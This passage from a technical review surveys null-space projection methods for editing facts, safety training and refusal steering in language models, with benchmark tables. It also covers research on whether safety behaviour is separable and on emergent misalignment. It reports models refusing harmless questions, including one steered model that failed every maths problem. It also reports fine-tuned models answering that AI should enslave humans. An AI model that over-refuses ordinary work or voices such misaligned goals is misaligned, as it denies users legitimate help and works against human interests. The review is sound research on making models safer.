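Specificity is measured on facts that may lie outside the protected sample. To test whether the guarantee holds within that sample, Liu and colleagues measured leakage, the change in the outputs for the protected keys. In LLaMA3-8B, leakage grew steadily over 2,000 AlphaEdit edits and was often larger than with MEMIT.

MEMIT's soft penalty often protected the listed keys better than AlphaEdit's supposedly hard constraint did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's eigenvalue cut-off, which allows small changes to the protected outputs. Unlike MEMIT, AlphaEdit does not penalize those changes.

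Their own editor, BetaEdit, restores the penalty and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits, adding the keys of earlier edits to the protected set. In LLaMA3-8B, a penalty weight of 0 or 10 left both efficacy and specificity near zero after 5,000 edits, while a weight of 10,000 preserved the neighbours but made many edits fail.

Liu and colleagues tested the editors under harder conditions than the other teams did. They made one edit at a time and counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's top choice. Even the unedited LLaMA3-8B passes about 22% of the neighbour prompts by this standard, so the specificity scores below aren't comparable with those above. Each cell gives efficacy, then specificity.

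| Edits to LLaMA3-8B | Specificity with no edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 22.3 | 99.3, 21.5 | 97.3, 19.4 | 96.8, 19.0 |
| 5,000 | 21.6 | 87.1, 14.4 | 0, 0 | 89.0, 15.1 |
| 10,000 | 21.8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 73.2, 10.2 |

BetaEdit was the only editor in the comparison that still worked in LLaMA3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits. The model's MMLU score was then 57.4, slightly below the 59.0 after 5,000 edits, but its specificity had fallen by more than half. In Qwen3-4B, BetaEdit's efficacy after 10,000 edits was 78.5%, and specificity fell from 14.0 to 3.8. A model can therefore keep its general knowledge while getting most answers close to the edits wrong.

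MEMIT did surprisingly well in the tests by Liu and colleagues. It still worked in LLaMA3-8B after 5,000 edits and AlphaEdit didn't, although Fang and colleagues had found MEMIT far behind AlphaEdit after only 2,000. Liu and colleagues gave both editors the same penalty for disturbing earlier edits, and their own editor failed by 2,000 edits without such a penalty. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that AlphaEdit's stability comes mostly from penalties. In GPT-J, however, AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT, with 95.9% efficacy after 5,000 edits compared with 74.5%.

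Models also differ in how much repair they need. When Liu and colleagues removed either the restored penalty or the projector's protection of earlier edits, LLaMA3-8B collapsed by 5,000 edits, but GPT-J lost less than a point of efficacy.

### Updating the protected space

AlphaEdit never updates its projector P, so later edits can still overwrite earlier ones despite the penalty against it. EvoEdit instead shrinks the free space after every batch. It takes the keys K of the facts it has just edited, computes PK (the part of those keys that lies in the free space), and finds perpendicular unit vectors that span it. With those vectors as the columns of a matrix Q, the new projector is

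P′ = P − QQᵀ

Suppose the free directions are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the edited key is (1, 1, 0). The part of the key in the free space is (0, 1, 0). EvoEdit removes that direction, so the next edit can use only (0, 0, 1) and can't change the output for the edited key.

Lyu and colleagues prove that, without a cut-off, EvoEdit protects the original sample and every earlier edit exactly, and that with a cut-off the error is bounded. In practice, EvoEdit starts from the same kind of approximate projector as AlphaEdit, so it doesn't fix the original leak. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), which extends null-space editing to several users, makes this point about the whole line of work, including BetaEdit and EvoEdit.

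Updating the projector helps earlier edits survive. Lyu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B one at a time, then retested the first 100. Accuracy on those edits dropped by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit, which updates the projector. On reworded prompts, it dropped by 34% and 7%, respectively.

In a further test of 10,000 edits made in batches of 100, EvoEdit reached an efficacy of 98.3% and a specificity of 63.9%, compared with 66.8% and 51.8% for AlphaEdit. Only GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, had a higher specificity (89.2%), but its efficacy was 7.8%, so it had hardly changed any answers.

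With EvoEdit, specificity fell from about 89% in the unedited model to 70.0% after 2,000 edits. It fell only another 6 points over the next 8,000 edits. Updating the projector therefore slows the damage that builds up over a long run, but does little to prevent early damage to neighbours.

The free space is also finite. In LLaMA3-8B, the keys for each edited matrix have 14,336 dimensions, and every edit with an unrelated key uses up one. After 10,000 such edits, fewer than a third of the dimensions would remain, though EvoEdit's cut-off saves some by ignoring small components.

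*LOKI* (2026) uses the null space of the model's own weights, without using the protected sample. For each fact, it selects which layers to edit. The paper reports gains of up to 14% over existing methods.

### Few edits with broad targets

Fang and colleagues suggest that null-space projection could improve a model's safety without harming its other abilities, but none of these studies tested that. A factual edit changes one statement about one subject, and problems come from making thousands of them. Safety editing usually takes only one or a few edits, but they have to cover a whole class of requests in any wording.

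A developer who makes only a few edits can largely ignore the collapse at 5,000 or 10,000, but the projector has no clear advantage with so few edits. After 300 edits to LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT had lost less than 1 point of specificity on the strict test and AlphaEdit had lost 3. The long runs matter more to developers who keep correcting facts in a safety-trained model, because the XSTest results suggest that they should retest its refusals as the edits accumulate.

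Breadth is a problem for the projector itself. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that projection weakens an edit most when the target's key overlaps heavily with ordinary keys. Harmful requests use ordinary words and grammar, so their keys probably overlap this way. A looser projector would weaken the edit less, but it would also protect less.

Harmful requests also often lack a subject for an editor to attach the change to. The editor could use the last token of the prompt instead, but this worked badly when Liu and colleagues tried it on facts. After 300 edits to LLaMA3-8B, efficacy was 54.7% with the last token and 96.8% with the subject, and the MMLU scores were 49.5 and 60.1. After 2,000 last-token edits, the model had collapsed. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so the edits interfered with one another. A single safety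 edit would have no earlier edits to overwrite, but attaching it to such a common token could still affect many harmless prompts.

The protected sample would have to change as well. Random facts from Wikipedia are a poor guide to how a chat model should respond to a nurse who asks about lethal doses or a novelist who asks how a character might pick a lock. A developer could add such requests to the sample, and the test with a tenth of the data suggests that better coverage would help. But their keys are likely to be close to those of requests the model should refuse, and a strict projector would then block most of the edit's effect on the requests it is meant to change.

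## Experiments with projected safety training and steering in language models

Safety training has to change how a chat model responds to a whole class of requests, however people word them, without changing its other answers. Since 2025, several teams have tried to confine that change with null-space projection, which AlphaEdit uses to edit facts. Some project the training gradients, and others project a correction that they add to the activations while the model runs. Their experiments used open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

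### What safety training costs

The alignment tax is the general ability that a model loses through safety training. Sun and colleagues define it as the model's score on a general test before safety training minus its score afterwards, so the figure depends on the test. Their method keeps each training step at right angles to a few reference gradients. To measure the alignment tax, they fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already refused some harmful requests, on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of responses that people have rated for safety and helpfulness.

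The model's score on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, rose from 56.6 to 97.3. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey precise instructions such as a minimum length, fell from 67.3 to 57.1. Its MMLU score fell by only 1 point, and its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose by almost 2. A further round of direct preference optimisation raised the StrongReject score to 99.9 and lowered the IFEval score by another 14 points.

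Developers usually try to reduce the tax by mixing general examples into the training data or by penalising drift from the starting model. When Sun and colleagues added 10,000 general examples to the fine-tuning data, the StrongReject score reached only 71.4 and the IFEval score hardly recovered, at 58.6.

### Projecting the safety gradient

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces both remedies with a projector. Its method, NSPO, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each training prompt, and a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, scores them. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This kind of training normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Niu and colleagues removed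 it because it pulls the model back towards its old, less safe behaviour.

The method starts with 1,000 general prompts, drawn at random from collections of everyday instructions, maths problems and coding tasks. It runs them through the starting model and records the vector that each weight matrix receives at every token. These vectors are the protected keys. The method builds a projector P from them as AlphaEdit does, but with a threshold of 0.0005, below which eigenvalues count as zero. At every training step, it replaces each matrix's gradient G with GP.

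Niu and colleagues prove that removing the protected directions from a gradient can't turn a step towards safety into a step away from it, if the steps are small enough. This is because the inner product of the original gradient G and the projected gradient GP equals ‖GP‖², which is never negative. If the whole gradient lies in protected directions, however, the inner product is zero and the model learns nothing, so the theorem doesn't establish how safe the training can still make it.

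The protected keys can also shift during training, because NSPO's threshold lets through small changes that build up. But Niu and colleagues compute P only once, from the starting model.

The table shows some of their results. The HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and ALERT scores are the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful response. GSM8K measures accuracy on school maths problems. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of prompts on which a judge preferred the model's response to that of Alpaca-7B, an older model. BFPO trains on a mixture of safety and general data without a projection. "Safety DPO" is direct preference optimisation on safety labels alone.

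| Model | Version | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | ALERT | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Original | 7.50 | 34.15 | 3.81 | 75.4 | 96.2 | 63.8 |
| | NSPO | 0.18 | 16.81 | 1.00 | 76.4 | 93.2 | 63.6 |
| | BFPO | 4.16 | 29.73 | 7.22 | 78.3 | 97.2 | 64.0 |
| | Safety DPO | 5.67 | 14.83 | 3.26 | 62.6 | 93.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Original | 13.83 | 41.88 | 8.62 | 81.7 | 94.4 | 71.7 |
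| | NSPO | 0.50 | 19.54 | 0.81 | 82.0 | 94.3 | 71.7 |
| | BFPO | 11.33 | 34.31 | 5.83 | 83.9 | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| | Safety DPO | 18.33 | 40.91 | 9.61 | 80.7 | 94.5 | 71.4 |

NSPO made both models much safer and changed most ability scores by no more than a point. The main exception was AlpacaEval, where Llama3-8B's score fell by 3 points. This test compares a model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B, a weak model, so it could easily miss a moderate loss of quality.

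BFPO kept ability at least as well as NSPO did, and on Llama3-8B it scored higher on six of the seven ability tests. Mixing in general data can therefore prevent the loss of ability without any projection. But BFPO was less safe than NSPO in 13 of the 14 safety comparisons across the two models.

The comparison with BFPO doesn't isolate the effect of the projector, because BFPO learns from a fixed set of responses and NSPO from responses that the model writes during training. A better test keeps the reinforcement learning the same and changes only the constraint. With no constraint, Niu and colleagues found that the models became safe but lost a lot of ability. With the usual penalty on drift, the models kept their ability but gave up much of the safety, and with the projector they kept most of both. A different penalty weight might have narrowed the gap. (The paper gives the weight as 0.1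 in one place and 0.001 in another.)

### Protecting a few average losses

In their main preference-optimisation runs, Sun and colleagues protect only two average losses, one on 200 examples of helpful responses and the other on 200 examples that test truthfulness. They remove the directions of both loss gradients from each safety gradient, which protects the averages only to first order.

The table gives their results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

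| Training | StrongReject | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.3 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuning with projection | 94.8 | 60.3 |
| Preference optimisation | 97.7 | 41.2 |
| Preference optimisation with projection | 85.9 | 63.8 |

In fine-tuning, projection recovered about a third of the loss on IFEval with little loss of safety. In preference optimisation, it recovered most of a much larger IFEval loss but reduced the gain on StrongReject by more than a quarter. The results were better for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where projection after preference optimisation raised the StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6 and IFEval stayed at about 63. An automated search for prompts that get past the safety training succeeded 24% of the time with projection and 54% without it.

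The reference data determines what the method protects. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, preference optimisation lowered Qwen's score from 3.3 to 1.6. The score was 1.9 when the method protected only helpfulness and 3.2 when it protected only truthfulness.

The results also depend on how often the reference gradients are updated. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, SimpleQA stayed at 1.5, no better than without projection. Updating every 5 steps raised it to 3.4. Updating every 2 steps gave the best StrongReject score (80.6), but IFEval fell to 59.9.

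They also compared their method with GPM, an older projection method that, like NSPO, takes its protected directions from activations. After fine-tuning Qwen, the two methods scored within about 1 point of each other on StrongReject, IFEval and MMLU. The clearest difference was on SimpleQA, where GPM scored 1.1 and the newer method 3.6. So for several broad abilities, using two well-chosen gradients worked about as well as using a much larger set of protected activations.

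### Steering with a switch or with a projection

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without training it. To induce refusals, a developer takes the average activation for prompts that the model refuses and subtracts the average for prompts that it answers, which gives a refusal vector r. Adding a multiple of r to the activations makes the model refuse every prompt, so a steering method needs a way to add the vector only for harmful prompts.

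Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use an explicit switch. Their method, CAST, changes an activation h to

h′ = h + f · αr

where α is the strength and f is either 1 or 0. The value of f depends on how closely h aligns with a condition vector c, which represents a kind of prompt. To find a c for harmful requests in general, they generated 90 prompts in each of 45 categories of harm, paired them with ordinary instructions, and took the main direction along which the two groups' activations differ. A search then picks the layer and the threshold at which the switch turns on. Developers can combine several conditions, so that a model refuses hate speech and adult content, or reverse one, so that it refuses everything except questions about law. Lee and colleagues worked with models of 1.8 to 32 billion parameters and released their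 code as a general toolkit.

When f is 0, the activations don't change, so steering has no effect on prompts on that side of the threshold. This holds without any assumption about null spaces. However, a harmless prompt that falls on the other side gets the full refusal vector.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the switch with a matrix:

h′ = h + λΔPh

P is a projector that removes the directions in which activations for harmless prompts mainly lie. It is computed from the last-token activations of about 14,000 harmless prompts. The 60% of eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are treated as the null space, however large those eigenvalues are. Δ is then fitted by regression on 2,000 harmful prompts so that ΔPh is as close as possible to r for each prompt, with a penalty on the size of ΔP. The factor λ sets the strength of the steering.

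Suppose harmless activations look like (1, 0) and harmful ones like (1, 1). P removes the first coordinate, so the harmless activation becomes (0, 0) and the harmful one becomes (0, 1), which Δ turns into r. An activation halfway between them, (1, 0.5), gets half of r. AlphaSteer therefore needs no threshold, but it gives borderline prompts a partial push towards refusal. Whether a push is enough to cause a refusal can depend heavily on the steering strength λ. Under one attack that scrambles the letters of requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 2% of the prompts at λ = 0.4 and 99% at λ = 0.5, the value that Sheng and colleagues use for this model.

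In *DNAlign*, Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute a new correction for every token. They first train a small network to predict, from the language model's current state, how a reward model (a model trained to imitate human ratings) will score the finished response. As the language model writes, the method runs up to 100 rounds of optimisation to find a correction that raises the predicted score. It then removes the part of the correction that lies along the main directions of the activations for neutral prompts, and adds the rest.

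DNAlign's null-space constraint, as Dang and colleagues call it, protects much less than AlphaSteer's. AlphaSteer applies the projector to the activation, so an activation in the protected space gets no correction. DNAlign applies it to the correction, which becomes orthogonal to the protected activations but need not be small. For example, adding the correction (0, 1) to the harmless activation (1, 0) gives (1, 1). This changes the next-token scores unless the output matrix maps the correction to zero.

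The algebra therefore doesn't guarantee that responses to harmless prompts stay the same, and the experiments suggest that they did change. On six harmless datasets, the correction often raised the reward model's average score, by as much as 81.9%. A second model, which rated overall quality, gave slightly lower scores on some of these datasets.

On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, DNAlign raised Qwen-7B's average reward from 0.55 to 0.94. RE-Control, an earlier method that also corrects activations during generation, reached 0.72. Vicuna-7B, the other model in the study, improved more than Qwen-7B. Dang and colleagues did not measure attack success rates or false refusals, so their results are hard to compare with the others. With the correction, answering 1,000 prompts one at a time took 124 minutes instead of 51, but answering them in batches of ten took 12.4 minutes instead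 of 10.6.

### False refusals

None of the 14 benchmarks in the NSPO study directly measures whether the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, which it could do even while scoring well on maths and general knowledge. This omission matters because the safety classifier scores only whether a response is safe, and a refusal always counts as safe. NSPO's reward therefore doesn't discourage excessive refusals, and only the projector can prevent them.

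Sun and colleagues report XSTest as one of their safety scores. On Llama3.1-8B, the score fell from 88.5 to 83.0 after fine-tuning, but only to 86.0 with projection. Because XSTest mixes harmless and unsafe prompts, a lower score could mean more false refusals or more unsafe answers.

Sheng and colleagues tested harmless and harmful questions separately. They used only XSTest's 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, and counted how many the model answered. To test safety, they rewrote 100 harmful questions using seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. All scores in the table are percentages, and the AlpacaEval scores use the original model as a baseline of 50.

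| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.0 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 81 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 65 |
| | CAST | 80.6 | 90.0 | 31.1 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 96 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 71.6 | 4.5 | 1 |
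| | CAST | 67.3 | 93.6 | 26.9 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 48.1 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.7 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 79 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 99.4 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| | CAST | 73.0 | 76.4 | 24.7 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 48.5 | 79 |

AlphaSteer added few false refusals. With it, Llama failed to answer 3 more of the 250 harmless questions than the original model did, Qwen 4 more and Gemma 7 more. AlphaSteer's protected set may have helped, because 4,000 of its harmless prompts came from a dataset made for research on when a model should decline a request. On two smaller Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the share of the same questions answered fell by between 2 and 3 percentage points.

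CAST did nearly as well on XSTest but failed every maths problem. When Sheng and colleagues plotted the values that control its switch, most maths problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused them. Sheng and colleagues are a rival team, and their version of CAST contrasts harmful prompts with general instructions, so adding maths problems to the harmless examples might have moved the threshold. The failure still shows that a switch can pass a test of false refusals and block a whole subject that the test doesn't cover.

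Surgical is a method meant to remove whatever causes false refusals from the refusal vector. On Llama, it left the GSM8K maths score at 80% but cut the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered to 62%, a drop that would not have shown up in a maths test.

Steering meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests can also make it easier to jailbreak. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that models steered this way still refused ordinary harmful requests, but Llama-8B-Instruct's resistance to jailbreaks fell by 35% to 55%. The methods that helped most with harmless requests generally left the models easiest to jailbreak.

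Broader tests of steering have found side effects on many other behaviours. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured 990 effects on untargeted behaviours, using five methods and three models. Of these effects, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful effects were also larger, making up 84.3% of the sum of squared changes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering with asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Some steering methods did better than prompting on particular abilities, but none offered a better overall trade-off across eleven kinds of side effect.

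### How much to protect

Niu and colleagues report that ability improved and safety declined in NSPO when they increased the protected set used to compute the projector from about 500 to 2,000 general prompts.

Their detailed scores for Qwen2.5-7B fit this pattern only loosely. The table's middle column shows the average percentage of harmful responses over six safety tests, and the last column shows the average score over seven ability tests.

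| General prompts in the sample | Harmful responses | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.1 | 58.8 |
| 1,024 | 4.9 | 59.3 |
| 1,536 | 4.8 | 59.4 |
| 2,048 | 4.5 | 59.2 |

The smallest sample gave the safest and least able model, but beyond 1,024 prompts the trend in safety reversed. The differences are also tiny, and most of the change in safety between the first two rows comes from SORRY-Bench, where the model gave harmful responses to about 13 more of the 440 requests. Changing the eigenvalue threshold had a more regular effect. When Niu and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0005, which protects more directions, harmful responses rose from 4.2% to 4.7% and ability rose from 59.1 to 59.3, though chance could account for much of this too.

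AlphaSteer gives much clearer evidence of the trade-off. When Sheng and colleagues cut the number of harmless prompts from 14,000 to 1,000, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.7% of jailbreaks instead of 91.9%. But it answered only 48% of the harmless XSTest questions instead of 91.2%, and its GSM8K maths score fell from 84% to 46%. With 3,000 prompts, it answered 58% of the XSTest questions, and its GSM8K score fell only to 78%.

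The two methods probably differ so much because they record different numbers of vectors. AlphaSteer takes one activation per prompt, so 1,000 prompts can cover at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions in this model. NSPO takes a vector at every token, so even 500 prompts probably supply more vectors than there are dimensions. Its smallest sample may already have covered most of the dimensions that the ability tests depend on.

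Sheng and colleagues also kept the sample fixed and changed the share of directions that they treated as free.

| Share of directions treated as free | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8 | 92.8 | 50.9 | 81 |
| 30% | 92.4 | 92.4 | 49.9 | 80 |
| 60% | 91.9 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 84 |
| 90% | 97.9 | 88.4 | 45.3 | 78 |
| 99% | 98.8 | 78.0 | 34.3 | 33 |

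The trade-off is steeper in some ranges than in others. Going from 10% to 30% improved safety by more than 10 points with almost no downside, while going from 90% to 99% added less than 1 point and ruined the model's performance at maths.

A sample can protect a subject it doesn't include. Sheng and colleagues measured coverage as the share of an activation's squared length that lies in the protected directions. For maths problems, coverage averaged 97% with the full sample and was still 92% with no maths prompts in the sample, presumably because maths problems share much of their representation with other instructions. Llama's GSM8K score stayed at 84% and Gemma's fell by 1 point, but Qwen's fell from 95% to 91%.

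## Measurements of whether safety behaviour is separate inside a language model

NSPO and AlphaSteer made models refuse more harmful requests with little loss on tests of general ability. One possible explanation is that safety behaviour depends on separate directions inside a model, which a developer can change without changing the directions used for other tasks. Researchers have tested this explanation by comparing the weights and activations behind safe, harmful and ordinary behaviour. Others have trained models on a single narrow task and checked whether the effects were limited to that task.

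### Comparing weight updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five open Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model has a base version and an aligned version, which its developer trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The alignment update is the aligned weights minus the base weights. The team ranked the directions in each weight matrix by how much of this update lies along them, and took the top ones as the candidate safety subspace.

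They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and kept only the part of the new update that lay in the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, this part should account for most of the effect of the harmful training but little of the effect of the maths training. As a control, they kept the part that lay in the same number of random directions.

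The table gives results for three of the models, using a subspace that contains half of all directions. Another model rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Whole update | Alignment directions only | Random directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | Maths accuracy | 13% | 36% | 25% | 22% |
| | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
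| Qwen-2.5 7B | Maths accuracy | 74% | 81% | 76% | 75% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama-2 7B | Maths accuracy | 20% | 30% | 26% | 25% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The alignment directions carried more of the effect of both useful and harmful training than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes along these directions strongly affect behaviour of any kind. Their claim that the directions amplify useful and harmful training equally is less well supported. In Llama-2 7B, the alignment directions carried about half of the harmful update's effect, compared with a quarter for random directions. For maths, the shares were 60% and 50%. The alignment directions may therefore matter somewhat more for safety, but they are far from specific to it.

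In the next experiment, which was closer to what a developer would want to do, the team fine-tuned the models on 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. This raised Qwen-2.5 7B's maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96. They then removed the part of the update that lay in the alignment directions, to test whether this would reduce harmfulness while preserving the maths gains. Both fell. Compared with removing random directions, removing alignment directions reduced maths accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate. Filtering out the directions that looked relevant to safety therefore suppressed general learning too. In the two models they checked, MMLU scores barely moved and refusals of harmless questions stayed at 3% to 6%, so neither a general breakdown nor blanket refusal explains the result.

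A safety subspace might still exist somewhere outside the alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. They took the main directions of two updates, wrote them as perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, and computed

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles, and 1 if one set contains the other. It needs a baseline, because large subspaces overlap by chance. Two perpendicular planes in three dimensions share a line and have an overlap of 0.5, but for two random planes the average is 0.67.

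Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. If safety had its own region of the weights, the alignment update and the harmful update should overlap most, since one makes the model safer and the other less safe. But in every model and layer, the largest overlap was between the maths update and the harmful update.

Some of that overlap may exist because both updates started from the same aligned model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the team also made their own safety-tuned models by training base models on safe answers alone, and there the largest overlap was between the safety update and the maths update. That test has a weakness, though, because the safety training was not very effective. It lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's aligned version scored 1.74. The team repeated the weight tests on a small Llama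 model made safer with direct preference optimisation, and got the same pattern.

These results count against defences such as SafeLoRA, which projects a later fine-tuning update onto the alignment directions to keep a model safe. They rule out a linear subspace that cleanly separates safety behaviour in the weights of these models, at least one that such methods can find. The experiments did not test for a nonlinear separation, so one could still exist.

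### Comparing activations

Ponkshe and colleagues also recorded a model's activations at every layer for 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The main directions of the activations for all three sets overlapped more than chance would predict, but the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. The result was similar when they replaced the maths prompts with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals.

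The conclusion that safety is not linearly separable in language models doesn't follow from overlap between subspaces. Suppose harmless prompts produce the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), and harmful prompts produce (4, 5) and (5, 4). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap between their subspaces is 1. Yet the coordinates add up to 3 for every harmless prompt and 9 for every harmful one, so a linear classifier can tell them apart perfectly.

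Harmful and harmless prompts produce different average activations. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) measured the distance between the two averages, adjusted for scale. At the layer where the distance was largest, it was 0.81 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.67 in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.60 in Gemma-4-E2B. The theorem behind LEACE implies that if there is any real difference between the averages, some linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. A conditional method such as CAST, which steers only when a prompt looks harmful, can therefore work even if the activations for both kinds of prompt have the same main directions.

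Ponkshe and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with steering. In their view, steering finds directions that strongly affect refusals at particular layers of one fixed model. That doesn't show that a stable subspace exists that is used only for safety and survives further training.

Separation might also be easier to find among learned features than among the original activations. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to split activations into separate features. The paper proves that the autoencoder can recover the safety-related subspace with arbitrarily small error, while a direct search among the original activations always leaves some error. The proof assumes that each activation is a sum of many meaningful directions plus noise.

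Learned features can still be entangled. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared features for harm with features that identify the language of the text. In late layers, where the safety signal was strongest, their average cosine similarity was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. The link was weaker in Gemma. An edit to the harm features in Llama or Qwen could therefore affect some languages differently from others. Even features at right angles may not be independent, because later layers are nonlinear and a change along one direction can alter the effect of another.

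### Why narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning experiments test separation by measuring a model's behaviour instead of its geometry. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before the training. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

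This training is the opposite of a safety edit, but it shows that changing one kind of response can shift a model's general behaviour. Whether that happens depends on the change. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. Refusing requests and behaving well in general are therefore partly separate, which is encouraging for edits that target only refusals.

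Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, investigated why the change spreads. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They then tried mixing in good advice on other subjects. Getting general misalignment down to 0% took 12 good examples for each bad one, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

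What worked was an extra penalty during training:

loss = error on the medical examples + λ × divergence from the original model on other subjects

KL divergence measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

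Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways. They repeated the comparison with a single vector added to the activations and with two sizes of LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model.

- **Efficiency:** They scaled each trained update up and down and measured its error on the medical examples. The general solution reached a lower error, and usually did so with a smaller update.
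- **Stability:** They replaced part of each update x with noise y at right angles to it, using √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where a larger ε means more noise. The error rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level.
- **Further training:** They started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. The model became generally misaligned.

In the comments on the post, one of the researchers offered a hypothesis for why the general solution fits the medical examples better, even though both solutions give bad medical advice. A narrow model has to recognise that a question is medical before it gives bad advice, and its training loss is high each time it fails to. For example, if the general model gives every training answer a probability of 0.6, its average loss is 0.51. If the narrow model gives 0.7 when it recognises the subject but 0.001 in the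 5% of cases when it doesn't, its average loss is 0.68, even though it does better 95% of the time. The post doesn't test this hypothesis, and another commenter doubted it because language models are very good at telling when a question is medical.

With a smaller λ, some models gave no misaligned answers until the team scaled up the trained update. These models had still learned the general direction, but the penalty kept it too weak to show in their answers, so testing the answers alone would have missed it.

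In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also failed to find an easy narrow solution. They tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset, and none produced a strong model that was better aligned in general and fitted the training data equally well. Narrow training also shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions, with moderate to high overlap.

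### Tying a trait to an instruction

A developer can also try to confine a change by altering the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to each training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The model learns to show the trait mainly when the instruction is present, so the trait affects its default behaviour less.

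The test used maths answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the aim was to teach a model only one of these two traits. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B under two system prompts that were not used in training, one of which also asked the model to be concise.

| Instruction during training | Capitalised English, standard prompt | Capitalised English, concise prompt | Ordinary Spanish, standard prompt | Ordinary Spanish, concise prompt |
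|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 35% | 75% | 4% | 0% |
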